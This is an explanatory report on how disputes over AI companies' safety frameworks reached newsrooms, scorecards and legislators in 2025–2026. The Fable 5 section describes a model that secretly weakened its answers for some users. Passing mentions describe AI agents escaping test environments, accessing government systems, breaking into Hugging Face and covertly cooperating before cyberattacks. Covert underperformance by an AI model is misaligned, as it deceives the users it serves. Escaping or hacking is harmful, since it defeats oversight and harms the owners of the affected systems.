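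- A footnote limits the relevant risks to those "arising from the capability thresholds", which might mean only the risks of a model that is close to a threshold or past it.

On the other side, Anthropic wrote in the system card that Mythos could "significantly affect our previous risk assessment" on sabotage, which sounds a lot like a significant extra risk. The post's writer asked Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, whether Mythos was in scope. Claude had also been the first to flag the problem about public deployment. Claude's answer was that there was a strong case that Mythos was in scope. The writer found this too strong and called the matter unclear.

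SB 53 defines deployment more precisely than Anthropic's policy does. The law counts a model as deployed once a third party can use it, unless the main purpose of the access is to develop or evaluate the model. The developer must publish its summary of risk assessments by then. Whether Anthropic published late under the law would depend on what the partners were mainly doing with Mythos, not on whether they were "the public". A breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy might not itself be illegal, because Anthropic says it addresses its legal duties in separate documents.

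It is unclear whether any newsroom took up the argument. The post's writer gave reporters little encouragement, describing the post as in some sense "nitpicking" and saying the details mattered mainly as evidence of whether Anthropic could follow a checklist.

### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

The third dispute began on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the general public, with a 319-page system card. Within hours, readers were angry about one paragraph in the card. The dispute was not about a framework, and the critics Fortune quoted did not accuse Anthropic of breaking one.

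Goldman (2026) explained the policy the next day in the Fortune article *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. If Fable detected a request for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models, it would still answer, but Anthropic would use "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness" that were "not visible to the user". Restricted requests about hacking and biology were instead passed openly to a less powerful model. Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

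That is a tiny share, but a customer doing this kind of work could not tell whether a weak answer was deliberate. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging other people's.

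Anthropic changed the policy within about a day. It told Wired, "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Flagged requests would now go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and users would see each time this happened.

Anthropic also said it had hidden the limits because people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so a visible one has to be sturdier and takes longer to build. It said a hidden one can target fewer requests and so catches fewer harmless ones by mistake. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms as it refined the visible version. Some customers may therefore have faced more interference than before, though they would know about it.

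The restriction stayed in place, which a reader of the headlines could easily miss. Fortune's headline includes the word "covert", and Goldman explained in the article that Anthropic was making the limits visible. The Wired headline that Willison reproduces refers to the company walking back the "policy", which sounds more like a full retreat. Willison, a programmer who writes a blog and newsletter, made the distinction, saying he was glad that Anthropic was dropping the invisible part but wished it would drop the refusals entirely.

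Goldman also quoted a former Anthropic employee who joked that Fable would now turn down people working on AI for cancer. Goldman described the policy as covering cutting-edge AI development, not medical research. The former employee may have meant that the filter would catch such work by mistake, but she doesn't discuss whether it would.

### Why newsrooms took up some disputes

Two disputes from 2025 make a useful comparison, because each also began with someone checking a company's conduct or promises against its text.

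| Dispute | Legal stakes | Who objected | Were customers affected? | News coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's insider footnote, 2025 | None apparent | A safety researcher | No | None found in searches |
| xAI's limit on dishonest answers, 2025 | SB 53 not yet in force | AI Lab Watch | Not obviously | The Information |
| GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards, 2026 | Possible violation of SB 53 | The Midas Project, Encode | No | Fortune |
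| Mythos risk discussion, 2026 | Uncertain | A LessWrong post | No | Unclear |
| Fable 5's hidden limits, 2026 | None apparent | AI researchers, developers, policy experts | Yes | Fortune, Wired |

California's SB 53 probably did the most to get the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute wider coverage. The disputed clause is hard to explain, and Fortune's February story never quoted it, but readers can easily understand the claim that "OpenAI may have violated California's new AI safety law". Mowshowitz thought this was the main advantage of SB 53, because a broken law is much easier to communicate than a broken framework. xAI's breach was numerically clearer and also had a named accuser, but there was no law to cite, and the story reached only a subscription site. OpenAI is also far more famous than xAI's coding model was, so the law doesn't explain all of the difference in coverage.

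A named accuser doesn't seem to be enough to get news coverage. Greenblatt criticized the insider footnote under his own name, and searches found no news story about it. The Midas Project also made a specific allegation that a reporter could put to the company and the Attorney General, and both replied.

Reporters could cover the Fable dispute without pointing to a law or a broken promise. The people who objected were customers, many of them with large followings, and reporters were already covering the launch. Goldman's colleagues had interviewed an Anthropic executive the day before. A reporter could also summarize the disputed passage in one sentence: the model will give you a worse answer and won't tell you. To explain the Mythos dispute, a reporter would have to define "publicly deploy", "significant" and "determine", and then admit that Anthropic might have complied.

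Anthropic could also fix the Fable problem without giving up the restriction, which may be why it moved so fast. OpenAI would have had to build safeguards it said it didn't yet have, or rewrite the clause while a watchdog was accusing the company of violating it.

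## How a close reading travels from a newsletter to a newsroom

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, complained on X that the company had dropped a promise about testing fine-tuned models. Fortune's readers learned of the change in April 2025 because two reporters quoted him. A detail of wording reaches a large outlet most quickly this way, when someone who knows the old text writes a few public sentences and a reporter who needs a reaction finds them. Newsletters can also bring such details to large outlets, but usually more slowly. xAI published a score showing that it had exceeded its own limit on dishonest answers, and The Information reported this five weeks later, crediting AI Lab Watch.

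A campaign group can save a reporter more work than a newsletter can. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53, it gave Fortune an accuser, a law and a charge that the company had to answer, though Fortune's story left out the disputed clause.

### Exclusives and advance briefings

Sometimes the company chooses which reporter gets a story first. Time had exclusives on Anthropic's stricter safeguards in 2025 and its dropped pause commitment in 2026, and OpenAI gave Axios the news about Astra first. In these arrangements, the reporter typically gets an interview or documents early and agrees to hold the story until a set time.

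Readers rarely see the arrangement, but one went wrong in May 2025. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, Time published its story on Claude Opus 4 and then took it down. The story reappeared at about 9:45 a.m. Pacific, when Anthropic made the model available, but it was stamped 6:45 a.m. Pacific. Lovely suspected a mix-up over time zones, which would fit the times, since 6:45 in California is 9:45 in New York.

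An early briefing gives a reporter time, which is most of what close reading requires. This may help explain why Time's story on Opus 4 was clearer than most same-day coverage. But the reporter is writing before outsiders know there is anything to check, so they can't yet point out a changed footnote. One remedy is to consult an expert before publication, as Time did in 2026 with Chris Painter of METR.

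Mistakes in the first story also spread, as when the Next Web repeated Axios' wrong date for OpenAI's framework.

### How two scorecards grade a framework

A scorecard turns many judgements about a company into one grade, which is easy to put in a headline. SaferAI, a French non-profit, grades only the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues describe the method in a paper. They adapted its 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies and analyses risks, what limits it sets, how it deals with the risks, and who is responsible. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they give a score, the passages it is based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

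In the March 2026 version of the paper, Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%, so the researchers think higher scores are feasible now. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, so these figures may be out of date.

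The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, grades companies more broadly. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sent each a survey, which five answered. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the results across areas. It keeps each expert's grades confidential.

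Safety frameworks are one of the six areas, so they make up a sixth of the overall grade. The institute took the four indicators for this area from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence, but left the grading to its own panel. The two scorecards can therefore differ on a framework, but they are not fully independent. The institute also uses AI Lab Watch's tracking of the companies' safety research, so some of that newsletter writer's work reaches newsrooms as part of a grade.

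| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Overall score | Safety frameworks grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Letter grades make some small differences look large. In the Future of Life Institute's December *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI had a C+ with a score of 2.31. It lost 0.03 points and dropped to a C. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points.

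A grade for frameworks is also hard to interpret without the accompanying comments. According to the institute, neither Z.ai nor Alibaba Cloud has published a framework, yet each is graded only one step below xAI, which has published one. The institute explains that the two Chinese companies' grades largely reflect Chinese regulation.

Anthropic's grade is the oddest because it rose from C+ in December to B- in July, even though the company dropped its pause commitment in between. The institute's first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse that change. One plausible explanation is that the panel gave credit for what Anthropic had added. The institute praised the policy for its detail and its commitments to outside audits, and version 3.0 had introduced regular Risk Reports. The panel also gained a member between the two editions, and its members are free to weigh the indicators differently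 each time. Someone who followed only the letter grades would conclude that the policy had improved.

### What the headlines kept

The simple grades in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index have had wider coverage than any close reading of a single clause. The institute lists the New York Times, the Financial Times, NBC News and Reuters among the outlets that covered the December 2025 edition.

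Axios covered the July 2026 edition under the headline "AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow", which rightly put the finding about frameworks ahead of the ranking. In its full report, the Future of Life Institute wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause, "some citing competitor-contingent conditions". The institute's own two-page summary and Axios both left out that last phrase, so their readers could not tell that some companies had tied their promises to what rivals do.

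Even the full sentence covers changes as different as Anthropic's deletion of its general rule and OpenAI's conditional exception. Axios did not name a threshold or give the grades for frameworks. It did explain how the experts graded, and it told readers that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action and that several of the institute's panellists share its concerns.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) came out a month later. Its headline was true by Anthropic's 0.04 points. The article warned readers that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs, and it mentioned the clauses that depend on rivals.

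Other headlines reported the worst grades. In *It's 'kind of jarring'*, a Fortune story on the December edition, Kulp (2025) reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had earned some of the worst grades possible "on an existential safety index". But existential safety, meaning readiness for extreme risks from very advanced AI, is only one of the six areas the index grades. The Independent reported the companies' overall ranking separately from their grades on existential risk, none of which was above a D.

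Headlines about SaferAI's work tended to present its judgements of companies' documents as judgements of their conduct. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) is an example, although the article itself described SaferAI's rating scale and explained that SaferAI had reviewed the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company's written policies may not match what it does. A company with good security but a vague policy, for example, would score badly.

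This confusion was already present in the safety groups' own statements. SaferAI wrote of "weak to very weak risk management practices", a phrase quoted in the Guardian story *AI firms ‘unprepared’ for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns*, which is preserved on the archive site News Sniffer. The Future of Life Institute's press release that month, Hardin's *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (2025), led with a race between companies.

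The appendix to SaferAI's work is probably the most useful part for a reporter and the least likely to appear in a story. It quotes the passages behind each score, so a reporter could start there and read the relevant clauses without going through twelve policies.

Companies have objected to the grading. Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open models, whose customers add their own safety controls. Axios didn't mention a possible conflict of interest. The institute says it chose panellists without conflicts, but one of them, Sneha Revanur, is the president of Encode, whose general counsel had publicly disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework that February. She is one of seven panellists, and OpenAI still came second, so there is little sign that her presence hurt its grade.

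### Tarbell's fellows

A newsroom can also take on a reporter who already knows how to read these documents. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit launched in 2022, trains such reporters and pays their salaries while they work at other outlets. According to its *Fellowship* page, fellows take a three-month course on AI and journalism, then spend nine months in a newsroom. They earn between $75,000 and $120,000, and senior fellows earn up to $135,000.

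Tani (2025) reports in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that Time has had four Tarbell fellows. Bloomberg, the Verge and The Information have also hosted fellows, and Fortune, TechCrunch and CNBC are now among Tarbell's partners, so the programme has reached several of the outlets that cover safety frameworks most often.

A little evidence suggests that the training works. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety lab Apollo Research, wrote that fellows who had interviewed him asked better questions than their senior colleagues and made far fewer factual errors. "They have read the paper," he explained. His comment appears on Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants, where he was recommending a $10,000 donation, so he is not a neutral source. Mowshowitz, also quoted there, thought the programme had helped at least one person who went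 on to do good work, but wasn't sure that would-be AI reporters needed fellowships.

Tarbell also publishes the newsletter Transformer. Both depend mainly on Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which manages the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving as the newsletter's primary funder, and Manifund's records show that 89% of the roughly $26 million Tarbell has received since 2022 came from the same donor.

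Tarbell now plans to fund newsrooms directly. In October 2026 it pledged to spend $10 million on journalism by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). The first grant was $480,000 for an NPR podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). Newton also writes Platformer, a newsletter about technology companies.

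### The dispute over who pays

In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to non-profits that criticised it. OpenAI complained privately to NBC. Tani reported that the company objected to who had paid for the story, not to the reporting. The Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, helps fund Tarbell. NBC then added a disclosure.

OpenAI had a point about disclosure, since readers should have known from the start that a group in the story was helping to pay the reporter. But the sum was small. Manifund lists $150,000 from the institute, less than 1% of what Tarbell has received.

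The broader charge is that donors who fear AI are shaping what newsrooms write about it. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by the 2025 class of 16 fellows, up from seven the year before. It found that safety and regulation were among the articles' most frequent topics, and that many of the angles were popular with effective altruists, a movement whose members often worry that AI could cause a catastrophe.

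Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, answered that neither the centre nor its donors have any say over stories. "Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments, or angles," he told Semafor. He said OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. Coefficient Giving also said it plays no part in coverage decisions. Its spokesperson, Naina Bajekal, used to be Time's executive editor. OpenAI declined to comment.

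These answers address editorial control, but the Examiner's charge is mostly about what gets covered. If a donor pays for more AI reporters and trains them on certain subjects, coverage may shift even without the donor editing a draft. Transformer openly states a core view that AI might soon transform society and pose large risks, and says it covers AI "through that lens".

The Examiner's evidence for a shift is weak, though. It did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters, who also write a lot about safety and regulation. And its list of suspicious topics included deepfakes, cheating and data centres' energy use, which worry many people who have never heard of effective altruism.

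Tani, Semafor's media editor, credited the fellows with real scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but thought editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. Semafor had briefly hosted a fellow itself. A media ethics expert Tani asked about the arrangement declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

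### Money from AI companies, and other interests

AI companies pay for journalism too. In September 2026 OpenAI added $10 million, half of it in product credits, to a fellowship programme run by the Lenfest Institute (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). Two months earlier it had renewed a $5 million commitment to local news, which Axios reported in another exclusive (*OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*, 2026). Much of this money helps newsrooms use AI rather than investigate it, so it is less likely to affect a particular story. But it could make an editor more reluctant to offend a donor.

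In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, the Pulitzer Center, which runs its own fellowship for reporters on AI, accuses technology companies of capturing the media with grants and pushing "extinction narratives". The Examiner, by contrast, blames the industry's critics for much the same narratives. The Pulitzer Center's *The Complicated Relationship Between Journalism Funding and Tech* (2026) also raises concerns about media owners. Jeff Bezos's Washington Post has run editorials in favour of data centres, often without making clear that Bezos is Amazon's largest shareholder.

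Several publications that cover safety frameworks have links to the companies that write them. Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter Import AI, co-founded Anthropic. Lovely disclosed in his article on Anthropic's ASL-4 promise that he had received money from the Omidyar Network, which has invested in the company. Marc Benioff, who bought Time with his wife in 2018, runs Salesforce, another Anthropic investor. Time also agreed in 2024 to license its archive to OpenAI.

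These interests are hard to see in the framework stories. Lovely accused Anthropic in his article of retreating from a promise. Time was generous to Anthropic in May 2025, but its February 2026 headline, though fair, was very unwelcome to the company. Transformer has also criticised Anthropic, although Tani describes Transformer's main funder as having ties to the company. A handful of articles can't rule out bias, and they don't show which stories an outlet decided not to pursue. Disclosure at least lets readers judge for themselves, and Lovely's was specific enough to be useful.

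### What each kind of outlet has room for

Lack of space, rather than bias, can often explain why a news story leaves out a qualifying clause. Axios covered the 2026 index, which runs to about 120 pages, in well under a thousand words, and had to spend some of them explaining what the index was. Similarly, a general reporter who wants to mention that OpenAI's disputed safeguard applies only to internal use must first explain what a framework is, what "High" means, and why anyone would need protection from a model that customers can't use yet, so an editor could reasonably cut the point about internal use and keep the accusation.

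Deadlines make this worse because a reporter with three hours will usually quote someone rather than compare two policies. eWeek's story on the index included more of the caveats than Axios' did, but it appeared in August, when the July grades were no longer news. A specialist who posts early gives a reporter on deadline something accurate to quote.

Newsletters have room for every footnote, but they have fewer readers than the mainstream press, and many posts assume that those readers know what ASL-4 or the LTBT is. Some specialists don't assume this knowledge, including the Center for AI Safety in *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, an issue of its newsletter for general readers. Transformer writes for a narrower group, decision-makers.

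The few audience figures that publishers give are for subscribers, who may not open what they receive. The Future of Life Institute claimed more than 44,000 newsletter subscribers in July 2025, in *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?*, and its page for the 2026 index gives more than 70,000. Newton claims more than 140,000 on an undated page, *About Platformer*, and says they include people in government and journalism. Whether a detail of wording reaches a newsroom may depend more on a few reporters subscribing than on the total number of subscribers.

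Newsletters vary in how they are edited. Transformer has a staff, fact-checks its articles and asks the people it criticises for a response. Lovely's article credits an editor but still needed a clarification, and Mowshowitz's posts on version 3.0 were thorough but contained mistakes. A reporter who uses a newsletter's finding should therefore check it against the framework, which takes far less time than discovering it did.

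## What officials can be shown to have noticed

News stories about a framework's wording matter more if people with power over AI companies read them. In August 2025, 60 British legislators accused Google of breaking its safety promises, more than four months after Fortune had made a similar accusation. The legislators may not have been following the press, because a campaign group had asked them to sign the accusation and could have told them everything they knew about it.

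### What would count as evidence

The best evidence that officials noticed an article is an official document that cites it. An official's reply to a reporter is nearly as good. For example, the California Attorney General's office knew of OpenAI's alleged breach of its own framework by the time it answered Fortune's questions in February 2026.

Repeated wording is weaker evidence that an official read an article, since the official and the reporter may both have copied the company's wording. A repeated mistake would be stronger evidence, for example if a senator gave the same wrong date for OpenAI's framework as Axios did.

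When officials change a proposal after someone criticizes it, the timing alone is weak evidence that they noticed the criticism. In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal law called the Great American AI Act. The draft used revenue to decide which developers it covered, and a reader complained online that a well-funded lab with nothing to sell could train a leading model and have no obligations under the law. Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, puts some duties on anyone who trains a large enough model. The complaint may have reached her, but Roll Call (2026) reported that the sponsors had released the draft "to hear from stakeholders, experts, and the public", and any of those people could have spotted the same gap.

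A missing citation doesn't prove much either, because a legislative aide who learns about a clause from a newsletter may never record the source. A survey of what aides read would help if it asked about AI newsletters and had a decent sample, but it is unclear whether anyone has run one. Newton's statement that Platformer's subscribers include people in government is no substitute, because he doesn't say how many or what they do there.

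### The British legislators' letter to Google

PauseAI UK, an activist group, made the accusation against Google in its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the chief executive of Google DeepMind. The group's volunteers emailed their MPs asking them to sign. The group showed the letter to Time before publishing it on 29 August 2025, and Fortune ran its own story that afternoon. Both outlets told readers that PauseAI UK was behind the letter.

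The published letter now has 63 signatories. Only 14 sit in the House of Commons. Another 22, including two bishops, sit in the House of Lords, and the remaining 27 belong to the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

The signatories objected both to the missing safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to what Google eventually published, a "minimal" model card without any real detail about outside testing. They made three demands:

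1. Google should define "deployment" so that it covers any model the public can use.
2. It should publish a timeline for releasing safety reports on all its future models.
3. For each model, it should say which government agencies and other outsiders tested it, and when.

The last two demands are sensible, but they go further than the commitments Google signed in Seoul. The signatories were therefore asking for new promises while accusing Google of breaking its existing ones. The first demand addresses a real weakness, since Google had described the model as "experimental" while letting anyone use it. Anthropic had much the same problem with Mythos in 2026.

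The letter never mentions Google's Frontier Safety Framework, or any capability threshold or safeguard. A legislator could have signed it without knowing that Google had a framework. Six signatories also gave PauseAI UK short statements, four of which are about how Google tests its models or who tests them. The most specific is from Baroness Kidron, a campaigner on digital rights, who wanted to "know the identity of those who have tested it". None of the six statements mentions which model capabilities would require Google to act.

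Parts of the letter seem to come from news coverage. The signatories complained that Google would not confirm whether government testers had taken part "even when directly questioned by journalists", and Fortune had reported in April that Google hadn't answered this question. They also refused to accept the "experimental" label as an excuse, as Tulsee Doshi, a Google executive, had used it when speaking to TechCrunch on 3 April. The letter doesn't name either outlet. The complaint about journalists' questions is the better evidence, because Google also used the label in its own publicity. It shows that whoever drafted the letter knew about the coverage, though the legislators who signed it may not have read any of it.

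The letter is also slightly inaccurate about the timing. Google published the model card 22 days after the release, not a month after. According to Time, Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests on 28 April, and concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The letter omits this document, but its complaint about outside testers still holds, since Google still hadn't named them.

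A Google spokesperson told Time that the company had shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The institute had received it only after the public release. The disclosure was probably the letter's most useful result, because it largely met the third demand for this model and Google had not given reporters the same information in April. The Seoul text calls for outside evaluators only "as appropriate", so the late access may not have broken a promise, but the government's testers had no chance to warn anyone before the release.

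Time wrongly dated the Seoul commitments to February 2024 instead of May. It also wrongly reported that xAI had yet to release any safety report for Grok 4, when xAI had published a model card nine days earlier.

PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told Time that the group was worried about other companies too and had picked Google because DeepMind is based in London. A company with a worse record but no office nearby might have escaped this kind of attention.

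### The Commons committee's report

In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), eleven MPs from three parties identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. None of them had signed the earlier letter to Google.

Several of the gaps match complaints that close readers had been making about companies' frameworks. The committee wanted a definition of acceptable risk, which the Federation of American Scientists had found missing from the first frameworks. It was also worried about models that companies use internally before release, the subject of the disputed clause in OpenAI's framework. It warned that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release", and Google had given the AI Security Institute late access of this kind in 2025.

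These similarities are only weak evidence that the MPs had read about the frameworks. The notes to the report's first three paragraphs cite the committee's own hearings, the British government, the OECD, and the head of MI5, the domestic security service, but no newspaper or newsletter. Witnesses at the hearings may have read plenty of both. The committee publishes their names and the written evidence, so a patient researcher could trace some of the points to their origins.

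In its summary, the committee cited recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments and accessed government systems. It concluded that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government". An MP could reach that conclusion without comparing two versions of any company's policy.

### How frameworks got into state law

Some American officials noticed that frameworks existed, because those officials made them a legal requirement. Williams and Freund write that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules. The contents SB 53 requires also overlap with the common elements that METR found in the companies' own documents. But legislators can adopt the idea of a framework without having noticed a particular clause in one, and they don't need to learn of the idea from a newspaper.

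Expert advice is the best-documented influence on SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* traces the law's approach to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which the state's governor had commissioned from academics. The state trusts companies to design their own ways of managing risk and to publish evidence about them, and gives government bodies some power to check. Campaigners were also involved, including Encode, one of the bill's sponsors. It is an open question whether the committee analyses of SB 53 and the RAISE Act cite news articles or individual clauses. Such a citation would be the strongest evidence that officials noticed the press coverage.

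A government can also gain this knowledge by hiring someone who has it. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives safety incident reports under SB 53. Williams and Freund thank a Michael Chen, presumably the same person, for comments on their analysis of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Williams worked on the Carnegie report. The agency therefore probably employs someone who knows Anthropic's framework far better than he could from reading the news.

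AI companies hire from the same small group. Two other contributors to the Carnegie report have since made the move. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who had criticised Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude Fable 5, went to OpenAI.

California still had to decide how closely to examine what companies publish. About a year after SB 53 passed, the Carnegie report treated the level of detail in frameworks as undecided and called on the state to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Officials can already check whether a company has published a framework, but it is harder for them to reject one as too vague until the state decides how specific frameworks should be.

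Even a detailed framework doesn't show whether a company is telling the truth. In a paper about auditing AI companies, Brundage and many co-authors (2026) wrote that outsiders "lack reliable ways to judge" whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. Reporters and officials can compare a promise with a system card, as critics did with GPT-5.3-Codex, but the comparison doesn't show whether the system card is correct.

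### Reactions to Anthropic's version 3.0

When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, the most visible official interest in the company concerned its dispute with the Pentagon. It is unclear whether any official commented on the new framework.

Williams and Freund thought the change would make officials less likely to react. Under the old policy, if Anthropic had released a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, they expected "significant public scrutiny and possibly regulatory intervention". Under the new one, Anthropic might publish a Risk Report admitting that the danger is unacceptably high and explaining why it is going ahead anyway. They didn't expect that to have the same effect. This seems plausible, because an official can recognise a broken promise from a headline but has to read a Risk Report, or find someone who has, to learn what the company admitted.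 But if the report said plainly that a model was unacceptably dangerous, a headline could convey that too.

### What got Washington's attention

Federal officials mostly seem to have reacted to events. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the American debate after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview that April. The shift was most noticeable among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. But officials could worry about a model that was very good at hacking without knowing that Anthropic had recently removed cyber operations from its framework.

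Something similar happened in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Members of Congress demanded urgent action to find out what had happened and prevent a repeat, according to *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Representative Ted Lieu cited the hack in support of a bill with penalties of up to $20 million a day. The press no doubt helped spread the news of the break-in, but it is much less certain that legislators also learned about the clause in OpenAI's framework that might have required the company to halt development.

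Letters from US senators to AI companies could be better evidence, because senators often mention the reports that prompted them to write. A letter would count only if it cited a story about what a framework requires or whether a company had followed it. A letter about a hack or a whistleblower wouldn't be enough, even if it arrived the day after a front-page story. It is unclear whether any senator has written a letter that qualifies.

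Campaigners' letters to senators show more directly what some people wanted legislators to notice. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders. They argued that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into whether AI companies were following their own safety commitments. They asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. They gave that summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts as reasons, but did not cite an article or a clause.

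The campaigners overstated their case somewhat. AI Lab Watch had shown, using only xAI's own documents, that one of xAI's models exceeded the company's limit on dishonest answers. The campaigners' claim is fairer for unreleased models, because outsiders mostly know only what companies choose to disclose about them.

Some organisations that signed the letter to the Senate, including the Future of Life Institute and Encode, also supply newsrooms with material. If a senator makes a point that has already appeared in Fortune, the senator and the reporter may have heard it from the same campaigner.

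Companies and experts also go straight to Congress. Gold (2026) reported in Semafor's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that in September AI labs and advocacy groups were giving congressional staff feedback on an unreleased safety bill. OpenAI had published a blueprint for federal regulation on 2 June, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Sixteen days later the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published Khan's (2026) *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary on the blueprint. Khan wrote it "for the question Congress actually has to answer", so legislators could get a close reading of OpenAI's proposal without waiting for newspaper coverage.

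The claim that officials learned the details from experts needs the same standard of evidence as the claim that they learned them from the press. Khan wrote for Congress, but that doesn't show that anyone in Congress read her. The evidence for experts' influence is stronger in California, where a named study shaped the law and an agency hired one of the specialists.

Congress may soon rely less on companies' own wording. By 4 December 2026 it had three serious bills on advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. The strictest, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the least prescriptive, would still make large developers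 publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit.

If a federal regulator decides what counts as dangerous, a changed footnote in a company's policy will matter less. Outsiders will need to read the regulator's own thresholds closely, but they may not be able to see them. Hiscott and colleagues reported that the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of advanced models in the summer of 2026 but decided not to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any of its thresholds came from the companies.

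### An unsigned proposal for a common scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short policy paper from November 2026, discusses the lack of shared thresholds. It names neither its author nor any sources. A link to one copy carries tags from a newsletter that NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, sent on 17 November, so the newsletter probably helped to circulate the paper. The paper asks whether Americans "have the courage" to act, which sounds more like a politician than a researcher, but that is a guess. Unless someone identifies the author, the paper can't show what any official had noticed.

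The author first complains that AI has "no common measuring stick". The US government sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories and requires specific safeguards for each, while a few AI developers write their own rules. The paper proposes that the government's standards agency, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies agree on hazard levels for AI and publish them within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and riskier models would need stronger protection. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models, and check the safeguards as the companies built them.

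This is a fair description of the problem. OpenAI's "High" is a level of ability, Anthropic's ASL-3 is a set of safeguards, and xAI's limit is a share of restricted questions answered, so an official could not tell which company had the most dangerous model by comparing the three. The author could have learned this from METR's comparison, a newsletter, a conversation with an expert or reading two of the frameworks, but the paper does not indicate which.

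The piece might have been better if its author had known the frameworks better. The author wants hazard levels modelled partly on laboratory biosafety levels, but doesn't mention that Anthropic had loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on them in 2023. The author also writes that outside researchers typically get involved only after something has gone wrong, yet OpenAI published outsiders' test results for GPT-5.3-Codex when it released the model. Finally, the author claims that companies write their own rules with "virtually no oversight", without accounting for SB 53, which already allowed California to take a large developer to court for not following the rules it had written.
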